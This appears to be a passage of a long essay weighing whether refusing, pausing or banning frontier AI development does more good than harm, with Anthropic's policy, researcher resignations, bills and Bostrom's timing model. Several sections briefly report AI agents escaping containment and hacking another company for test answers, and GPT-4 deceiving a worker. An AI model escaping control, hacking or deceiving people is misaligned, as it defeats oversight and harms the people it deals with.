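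Google's refusal did affect its own conduct. Later in 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. The Pentagon adopted its own ethical principles in 2020 after a long public consultation, though it is hard to say how much the protest contributed.

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In effect, the company accepted the objection that refusing leaves the work to less scrupulous builders. The pledge had lasted less than seven years, and the employees who won it had no way to enforce it.

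### How refusal can change the numbers

The calculation treats p, d and the two amounts of harm as fixed, but defenders of refusal reply that refusers can change them.

Jonathan Zong and J. Nathan Matias argue in *Data Refusal from Below* (2024) that refusal is an act of design, because refusers are trying to reshape a system. They suggest judging a refusal by whether it serves individual or collective interests, whether it reacts to past harm or prevents future harm, how much change it makes possible, and whether it reduces or shares out the penalty for refusing. They were writing about people whose data companies collect, but their criteria also apply to builders. IBM lost little by withdrawing, and the police had the same options as before. Microsoft's withdrawal did more as an act of design, at least in theory, because the company named the kind of law that would make the technology acceptable.

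The economist Albert Hirschman gave another reply in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He distinguished *exit*, or leaving an organisation, from *voice*, or complaining from inside. Exit can weaken voice, as when the parents who care most about a school are the first to take their children out. Rashad Robinson made a similar complaint about people who quit Facebook. But voice also depends on the possibility of exit, since managers can ignore people who will never leave. At Google, a dozen resignations made 4,000 signatures harder to dismiss. Hirschman later found that exit had also strengthened voice in East Germany in 1989, when mass emigration helped prompt those who stayed to protest.

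Hirschman also discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. They could tell themselves that policy would be even worse without them. He noticed that this reasoning becomes more persuasive as the policy gets worse, so a person who accepts it may never resign. Similarly, the ceding objection makes a stronger case for staying in the business the more careless the rivals are, however badly things are going.

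Careful builders can also make careless ones more likely to succeed. A respected company makes a dubious technology look normal, trains engineers who move to other firms, and shows investors that it works. Suppose p is 0.6 and d is 0.7. Refusing leads to 6 units of harm and building to 5.8, so building is slightly better. If the careful company's presence raises the rival's chance of entering to 0.9, building leads to 6.7 units and becomes the worse choice. Nobody can measure this effect precisely, but a builder who ignores it assumes that its example has no influence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its case for building frontier AI on the assumption that its example does have influence.

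### Anthropic's case for building

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and that a careful company can reduce the risk for the whole industry. It can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, and its responsible practices attract talented staff, which encourages competitors to copy those practices. When a recruit accepts a job because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

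He calls this the "Race to the Top", and denies that it means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. His case therefore doesn't depend on displacing anybody, and could hold even if p were 1 and d were 0, provided that Anthropic's example makes its rivals less harmful. This means influence can justify building in a crowded field, where displacement almost never could. If there is one rival, its harm has to fall from 10 to less than 6 to make up for the 4 that Anthropic adds. If there are five, their combined harm is 50, and an average reduction of slightly more than 0.8 each is enough.

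But bad influence multiplies in the same way. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If competition with Anthropic makes each of the five rivals hurry enough to do 1 more unit of harm, its good example has to be worth more than 1.8 units per rival. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic encourages other companies to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as to the top, and that its idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can exert some of this influence from second place.

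Aiming for second place deserves more attention than it gets, though it would be an odd goal for a business. A company that deliberately stayed a few months behind could still publish its methods and recruit on its principles, and would give its rivals less reason to hurry. Amodei replies only that publishing and recruiting in this way have less effect from second place. His evidence for the strength of that effect is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he doesn't compare it with the effect on how fast rivals move.

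### When Anthropic says it would pause alone

Displacement plays a larger part in Anthropic's safety policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, but it dropped that commitment in a February 2026 rewrite. In the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and that the world might be less safe as a result.

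An appendix describes two cases in which Anthropic would delay anyway. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it would hold back until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer thought it had a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic would delay until it was at least as safe as they were.

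These conditions follow from the replacement calculation. With no competitor close behind, p is low, so refusing does little harm. If the competitors are as careful as Anthropic, building keeps no careless rival out, so the argument for building fails however large p and d are. Anthropic most expects to have several close rivals, at least one of them careless, and it makes no promise to stop in that case.

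The policy is consistent, but a reader can't easily check it, because Anthropic itself estimates p, d and its own carefulness. "Clear evidence" that no rival is close will also be rare, because the industry keeps its most capable models secret. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz presents the rewrite as abandoning a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The company keeps some promises that don't depend on competitors. For example, it will maintain its protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. In April it also updated the policy's web page to make clear that it was free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026).

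In November Anthropic used that freedom to delay the release of its latest model for six weeks and limit employees' use of it while researchers worked on safeguards against misuse and unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay in January. The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's share price doesn't prove much, and investors might react differently to a delay of two years. But a company can evidently stop for a few weeks without falling behind, so the argument against one company pausing alone applies much more to long pauses than to short ones.

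### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

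*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Coxon's complaint: safety work can't withstand the commercial pressure, and private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon had revealed no specific wrongdoing. That is fair, but Coxon's argument didn't depend on revealing any.

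The ceding objection is weak against Coxon. Anthropic can fill his job, so p and d are both close to 1, but his successor will presumably train models much as he did. If he and his successor would do the same harm, the threshold is 1, and his staying would have prevented no harm, though by the same reasoning his leaving directly prevented almost none.

Coxon's exit drew unusually frank statements from two research leaders at Anthropic, much as Hirschman would have predicted. His post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and leaving two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested may have helped his credibility. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said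 Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, the other research leader, wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Hubinger and Marks could speak frankly and with authority because they still worked there. If everyone who shared Coxon's view had left with him, reporters would have had only former employees to quote, and the companies could have dismissed them as out of date.

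### Bengio asks safety-minded staff to leave

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, went further in an October open letter in the newsletter Transformer, asking researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026). He acknowledged good reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

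This last point challenges safety staff's natural assumption that their own work reduces harm overall. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw makes one model safer. If fixing the flaw also lets the company release the model three months earlier, or persuades regulators that they needn't step in, her work may do harm as well as good. Which effect is larger depends on whether her managers would have released the model with the flaw, and she may know that better than Bengio does.

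Bengio also observed that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally, and they can't all be right. If two companies each rate their own harm as 4 and the other's as 10, both will conclude that they should build, although at least one of them must be wrong. Bengio thinks none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. He can therefore accept that p is 1, because no value of p or d justifies joining in if every company would do roughly the same harm.

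Amodei gave the company's side in an essay the following month. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. So he and Bengio disagree more about whether anybody can yet do the work well than about whether somebody else would do it. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for superintelligence supports Bengio's view, although a company without a plan can still be more careful than its rivals.

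The actions of employees who stayed offer a different answer to Bengio. In July more than 1,200 people at the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, adds that both their companies endorsed the letter. The same request from 1,200 former employees would have been easier to ignore. But signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and managers have less reason to worry about it if none of the signatories would ever resign. Employees could make it more forceful by saying in advance what would make them leave, such as a decision to train a stronger model without the safeguards the company had promised.

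They may not have long to use this power. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company that can replace a departing researcher by adding computing power has much less to fear from a resignation than one that must find another expert.

People who leave can also continue the work elsewhere. Bengio wants people to join non-profits such as LawZero, which he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is also recruiting, so he has an interest in persuading readers. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. His *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) describes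 former colleagues who feel they must either let less conscientious people take their place or risk taking part in enormous harm.

Benton's move avoids part of that dilemma. Anthropic loses a safety researcher, whose replacement may be less experienced, but METR, an outside evaluator, gains someone who knows what to look for. Anthropic has since given METR and other organisations "employee-like access" to its models, so METR's staff may see much of what insiders see. But they can't decide what the company builds, and their access lasts only as long as the company or a law allows it.

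### Shared limits

Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". The probability p that another company will build depends largely on what other companies decide, and they are making the same calculation, so p isn't fixed as the phrase implies. Suppose two companies each think the other will build with probability 0.9, and that each would displace half of the other's work. Then p × d is 0.45, just over the threshold, so both build, as each expected the other to. If each instead believed the probability was 0.7, p × d would be 0.35 and neither would build.

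An agreement is the obvious way to lower p for everyone at once. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki suggested such limits in November 2026. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a fuller proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

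The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman and Brockman suggest *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. It has the advantage of being a single number, but two models that predict text equally well may have very different abilities after further training. A company might therefore stay under the limit and still build something dangerous.

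Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also argued that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies are not left behind. This implies that they think others would probably continue the work if one company stopped alone, and that rules could make this less likely. OpenAI said it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September after one of its AI agents broke out of the environment meant to contain it. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

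But the proposal lacks the measures that would lower p. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't set the first limit, choose anyone to check compliance, or provide a penalty for cheating. Without a checker, each company has to guess what the others are doing, as it does now. Some checks are necessary, but they needn't be perfect, since in the example they only have to reduce the suspected chance of cheating from 90% to 70%. Benton adds that companies that agreed to hold back together could face prosecution or lawsuits under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, so they would need legal protection from the government.

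Amodei wants the government to have a larger role. He has proposed legislation that would require testing and evaluators inside the companies and limit how fast AI systems may be used to build better ones. Such a law would bind even companies that don't want to sign an agreement. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, because a company can end a pause sooner by developing good safeguards.

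An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, which is why Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, rejected a pause. Axios quotes him as saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Bessent assumes that p is 1, but his concern is which country is ahead, not whether American models would displace Chinese ones within China. Being ahead is a positional benefit that only one country can have. Like the job applicants who all polish their letters, both countries can hurry without either gaining a lead, but they would also both reach the dangerous systems sooner. Amodei proposes seeking a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict its supply of advanced chips. The restrictions would lower p by making it harder for China to catch up during a pause.

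Companies that want shared limits could start by supporting outside checks on themselves. OpenAI's proposal lacks an outside checker, such as an auditor with legal powers. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused the company of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

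## Whether pausing frontier AI abandons the sick and the poor

If auditors could enforce shared limits, every company could stop at the same time without falling behind a careless rival. That would largely answer the ceding objection, but it would make the deprivation objection as strong as possible, because nobody would be building the tools that people went without.

Marc Andreessen, who had complained when India stopped Free Basics, raised this objection in his 2023 essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his claim that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*, he also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that a death AI would have prevented is "a form of murder".

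Delaying AI can lead to deaths, but that does not make it murder. If everyone who fails to prevent a preventable death were a murderer, so would be anyone who buys a new sofa with money that could have paid for mosquito nets. Fortune (2023) replied to the murder charge by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and by raising the lives AI might end. Politicians and scientists have since proposed to stop work on the most capable general models, which many people hope will transform medicine, so defenders of a pause can no longer say that it poses no risk to medical progress.

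### Tools that exist and cures that don't

A pause on training stronger models would leave people free to use the models they already have. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found 29% more breast cancers than ordinary screening and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, can save biologists months in the laboratory. AI Consult, the tool for clinicians in Nairobi, costs a few cents per patient, though it hasn't reliably improved patients' health. All three tools could stay in use during a pause, and the current clinical trials of drugs that AI helped to design could continue.

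A pause would delay or prevent discoveries that require stronger models. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), a statement from a Washington think tank, argues that more capable AI "could accelerate medical breakthroughs" and lower costs for families. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes for cures for every disease and for treatments that regrow the neurons Alzheimer's destroys.

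Even Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach people all over the world. This could make a pause less harmful. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, a year without stronger models might delay few cures. But if stronger models would design drugs that usually passed their trials, when most now fail, losing that year would do far more harm.

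### The cost of a year's delay

About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause caused a one-year delay in a technology that would prevent half of those deaths, about 30 million more people would die.

The pause might also give researchers time to make AI safer. There are about 8 billion people, so the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of human extinction by

30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points

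The answer depends on how much the technology would do and how long the delay lasts:

| Share of deaths the technology would prevent | Length of delay | Lives lost through delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 year | 6 million | 0.075 points |
| Half | 3 months | 7.5 million | 0.094 points |
| Half | 1 year | 30 million | 0.375 points |
| All | 1 year | 60 million | 0.75 points |
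| Half | 10 years | 300 million | 3.75 points |

Whether a year's pause is likely to reduce the risk by 0.375 percentage points depends on how large the risk is. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within a decade. If it is 10%, the pause has to remove about 1/27 of it to break even. If it is 1%, the pause has to remove more than a third, which is much less likely. If it is 0.3%, the pause can't break even, however well researchers use the time.

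A pause could also increase the risk. Bostrom points out that chips and algorithms may keep improving while companies hold back, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. In that case, people would die because of the delay without it making AI any safer.

Counting deaths also treats giving someone ten more years as equal to saving a child. Suppose new medicine would give the people it saves 10 more years each on average, while extinction would take 40 years from everyone alive. The delay would then lose 300 million years of life and extinction would lose 320 billion, so the break-even figure falls to about 0.09 percentage points. If the technology stopped ageing and let people live for centuries, the figure would return to 0.375, because extinction would take those centuries from everyone as well.

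Counting future people changes the answer much more. A year's delay hardly affects how many people will ever be born, but extinction prevents all later births. If ten people will be born for every one alive now, extinction ends or prevents 88 billion lives, and the break-even point is about 0.034 percentage points. If a hundred will be born for every one alive now, it is under 0.004. People who think never being born is no loss to anyone will reject this step, which philosophers have debated for decades.

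### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for a fatal heart condition. The patient might die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He thinks the Russian roulette comparison that critics of AI often make is misleading, because someone who declines to play isn't already dying.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which works out at 1,400 years of life. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching when

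(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much the later centuries are worth, as his own formulas show:

| Assumption about life after a successful launch | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 97% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good as life now, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 72% |
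| 1,400 years, no better than life now, with the same discount | 44% |
| 60 years, all equally valuable | 33% |

An average can also hide how many people would die. In a footnote, Bostrom says that x could stand for the share of people expected to die. The same arithmetic would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years. He doesn't call such a launch acceptable, and his claim is only about life expectancy.

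These thresholds compare launching now with never launching. They bear on a permanent ban, but someone who wants a pause can accept every one of them. For a pause, the relevant question is how long to wait. Let p be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate now (1 in 40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). Bostrom finds that the best delay is

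(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the part in square brackets is 1 or less. Some results, before any discounting:

| Risk of launching today | Safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 5 weeks | Wait 1.6 years |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 3.2 years | Wait 2.6 years |
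| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 7.3 years | Wait 3.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate pace, because a short wait is enough if it improves quickly and waiting achieves little if it barely improves.

However, the model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With a death rate close to the real one and a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch time in the model moves from immediately to roughly four or five years from now.

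Bostrom himself favours a kind of pause. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after human-level AI exists, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. A campaigner who thought the companies had nearly reached human-level AI could use his paper to argue for a pause soon.

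Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that the calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would use it to make acceleration sound desirable. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but thought its implications worth working out. In a preface to the online version of the paper, he says he had also planned to analyse the risk to humanity's whole future, but set this aside for length. That analysis might have favoured longer delays, since he argued in 2003 that, if future generations count fully, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

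### Who loses most by waiting

People's interests also conflict in ways that averages don't show. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, while an 80-year-old in a rich country has something like a 5% chance. Suppose a year's pause would cut extinction risk by one percentage point, and the new medicine it delays would save either of them. The 20-year-old should want the pause, but the 80-year-old should not if she thinks only of herself. Any delay would probably be fatal for someone with terminal cancer.

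Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable people should. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as he notes many policy analysts do, it should launch sooner. He also worries that the people who decide will never be very old or very ill, and will keep finding reasons to wait. This is the privilege objection again, with more at stake than a missed party or a lost job.

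Bostrom's argument is convincing about the sick, but less so about the poor. He argues that poor people can expect to die sooner. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the difference in remaining years of life but doesn't remove it. He leaves aside who would get the new treatments. Effective drug combinations for HIV appeared in 1996, but ten years later most Africans who needed them still couldn't get them. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that existing medicine can prevent or treat. A child with malaria needs a clinic with drugs in stock, and may still lack one after a laboratory has cured Alzheimer's. Superintelligence might make medicine so cheap that access stopped being a problem, but that is a further hope beyond the cures themselves.

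Not all older people want to hurry, either. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Olle Haggstrom writes that he is 58 and would like to survive to 65 without AI killing him. He calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bernie Sanders, the senator behind the main American bill to ban superintelligence, is 85. Bostrom suggests that such people may think the risk is higher than he does, or may care about their grandchildren. He expects concern for family to roughly cancel out, since the young also care about their parents.

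Bostrom rejects the view that a person who has lived 80 years has had her share, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health, and the relatives and others who answered for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. A campaigner who assumes that old people won't mind waiting may be making the same mistake.

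### Can a ban spare the useful tools?

Microsoft and Facebook had to decide how to withdraw a technology without taking it from blind users. Limiting what a tool could do worked better than checking who used it. A ban on superintelligence that forbids only systems above a certain level is a similar approach.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, took this approach in its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The Statement accepts that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, and calls for prohibiting only superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another bill, quotes the Statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A law enacting this prohibition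 would have to define exactly where superintelligence begins, which a short public statement can leave open.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says the announcement mentioned an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to an assignment.

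The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On a broad reading, this covers chatbots that blind people and doctors already use. Three weeks later, when the sponsors unveiled the bill, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it defined superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

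The bigger problem is the bill's list of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from a libertarian magazine, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. They also said these models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Reason points out that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use.

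Casar denied that the bill would pause all AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". It also lists more of the traits covered by the bill, including the capacity to deceive humans and to help design biological weapons. Be My Eyes used OpenAI's GPT-4 for the first version of Be My AI. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve an online puzzle for it by pretending to have a visual impairment. If that counts as a capacity to deceive, the bill could take a tool away from blind people.

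The trait about weapons creates a different difficulty for medicine. A model that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a more dangerous virus. Regulators would therefore have most reason to refuse the exemption that patients would most want. The penalties could also deter builders from permitted work, since they include up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A small company that sells hospital software might withdraw a harmless product if its lawyers weren't sure it was legal.

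Better drafting could fix much of this. The bill could exempt every model released before a certain date, unless regulators showed that a particular one was dangerous. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Reason notes that the current bill uses the term once and never defines it. Banning that process would affect how companies make new models and could leave existing ones alone.

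A carefully written ban can spare the tools that people use now, but it would still block any cures that only a forbidden system could find. Some exemptions also carry risks. Bostrom warns that exempting national security from a pause could push AI work into military hands, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in weapons.

### What poorer people say about a pause

So far, the campaign against superintelligence doesn't seem to fit the common defence of refusal, that it comes from people with little power over technology. Cappelletti reports that supporters of the Act include a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who may be brave to say so but are hardly marginalised. Two of the best-known supporters of the Statement, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are among the most honoured scientists in the field.

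The campaign has public support in the United States. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its Statement, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute had an interest in the result, but the margin is very large.

The national total in a poll of Americans doesn't show what poorer Americans think, or what people in Kenya or Indonesia think. Other surveys give mixed hints, since poor Americans are more likely than rich ones to avoid using AI, but people in several poorer countries are more hopeful about it than Americans are. Neither result measures support for a pause. A mother in rural Kenya may want an AI tutor for her daughter without wanting superintelligence, and someone who never uses a chatbot may still hope that AI will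 cure her husband. Both critics and defenders of a pause should be cautious about claiming to speak for people like these.

The wording of the question matters too. Wright (2026), in *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?*, suggests that many people would not accept any chance of extinction in exchange for help with their email. Most people would agree. If the same risk came with a cure for cancer, more of them might hesitate to reject it, so a fair poll would have to mention both benefits.

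The Statement's demand for "strong public buy-in" would give ordinary people a say, but it doesn't specify which public. If only Americans count, sick people in poorer countries, many of whom are more hopeful about AI than Americans are, have to wait for American approval. If everyone counts equally, China and India have far more votes than the United States. Bostrom's worry about permanent delay also applies, because nobody knows how to measure strong public buy-in, which makes it easy to claim that it hasn't been reached.

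### Does one pause make the next easier?

Simpson argued that people who quit Facebook make it easier for others to follow. Leaders of AI companies often talk as if they too would pause if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects some examples. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. If they meant it, one credible pause could lead others to pause.

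Promises of this kind have a poor record. Another release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* of 3 September, cites Meta's statement that it would "stop development" of AI it couldn't make safe, and similar commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It says none of the companies took meaningful steps to honour them. OpenAI's temporary pause came that month, and Anthropic's delayed release and OpenAI's proposal for shared limits followed in November. This order fits Simpson's account, but each company was mainly reacting to the dangers of its own models, so nobody can tell whether one pause led to the next.

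Competition between AI companies also resembles the lottery for a job more than it resembles Facebook, because each company that abstains gives the others more to gain by carrying on. A pause can still help the next company if it produces evidence. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind is for the leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause can't become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the company has found a clear danger by then, it may persuade the competitor to stop too. Bostrom puts the lead at a few months. On the earlier assumptions, a three-month pause would lead to at most 7.5 million more deaths, and fewer if the competitor releases the same technology when the pause ends.

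Safety techniques that the leader shares with its competitors could also do harm. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk. Suppose a reckless government would launch at a 20% risk of extinction but not at 30%. If the leader shared a technique that cut the risk from 30% to 20%, that government would launch, and the world would face a danger it would otherwise have avoided.

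Casar doesn't want to wait for companies to set an example. He told reporters that letting them make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other ...". A company's pause might still help a law pass by showing legislators that stopping is possible.

### Is there a substitute for a cure nobody has found?

Baumer and Silberman asked whether an approach with little or no technology would work equally well. It would work better against much of what kills poor people, because bed nets, vaccines and clean water already exist. But people can pay for these measures whether or not AI companies pause, so the measures can't make up for the lives lost because of a pause unless the pause somehow leads people to provide more of them.

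A gardener who avoids AI can ask a neighbour about the soil instead, but people with Alzheimer's have no low-tech substitute for a cure. Defenders of a pause have to accept that the cure will come later and that some people will die before it arrives.

Supporters of a pause can limit how many people it would harm. Ordinary medical research would continue, and so could work on specialised AI. AlphaFold predicts protein structures but can't write an email or hack into a computer, so a well-drafted ban wouldn't cover its successors. Karen Hao's argument for small, purpose-built models is stronger for medical research than for a clinic that treats every kind of complaint, because a research team usually knows which problem it wants to solve.

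Medical progress without superintelligence would also make waiting much less deadly. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Someone who waited 50 years for safer AI would then face today's death rate for five years and about a tenth of it for the other 45, which is about the same total risk as nine and a half years at today's rate. Anyone who campaigns for a long pause therefore has a strong reason to campaign for medical research too, and for faster trials of drugs that existing AI has helped to find.

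### People who never chose the risk

When Thomas uses Be My AI to read a label, he bears most of the risk of a mistake. The risks of an AI tutor in Sierra Leone fall mostly on the children in the classroom, and a school can stop using it. The people a tool directly affects can often judge whether it is worth having, so it seems high-handed for a distant campaigner to refuse it for them.

Superintelligence might kill people who never used it and had no vote in the country that built it. Bostrom's patient can consent to her own operation, but a closer comparison would be a treatment that might cure her but might also release a deadly infection into the whole hospital. Her consent wouldn't be enough, however ill she was, and the other patients could reasonably refuse even if many of them were dying too.

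A pause also affects people who never agreed to it, such as a man with motor neurone disease. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which would favour the pause. If a death from AI counts as ten times as bad as a death from a disease that AI might have cured, the break-even point for the one-year delay falls from 0.375 to 0.0375 percentage points. But a government that threatens to imprison people for building frontier AI is doing more than failing to help. The man could say that it is stopping his rescuers, and the government would have to answer that it had good reason to think they would endanger everyone else.

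The answer depends on evidence that can change, so the government could set the pause to end on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, publish its estimate of the risk at each renewal decision, and give patients' organisations a formal part in that decision. The man might still die before the pause ended, but he would at least have had the chance to argue against it.
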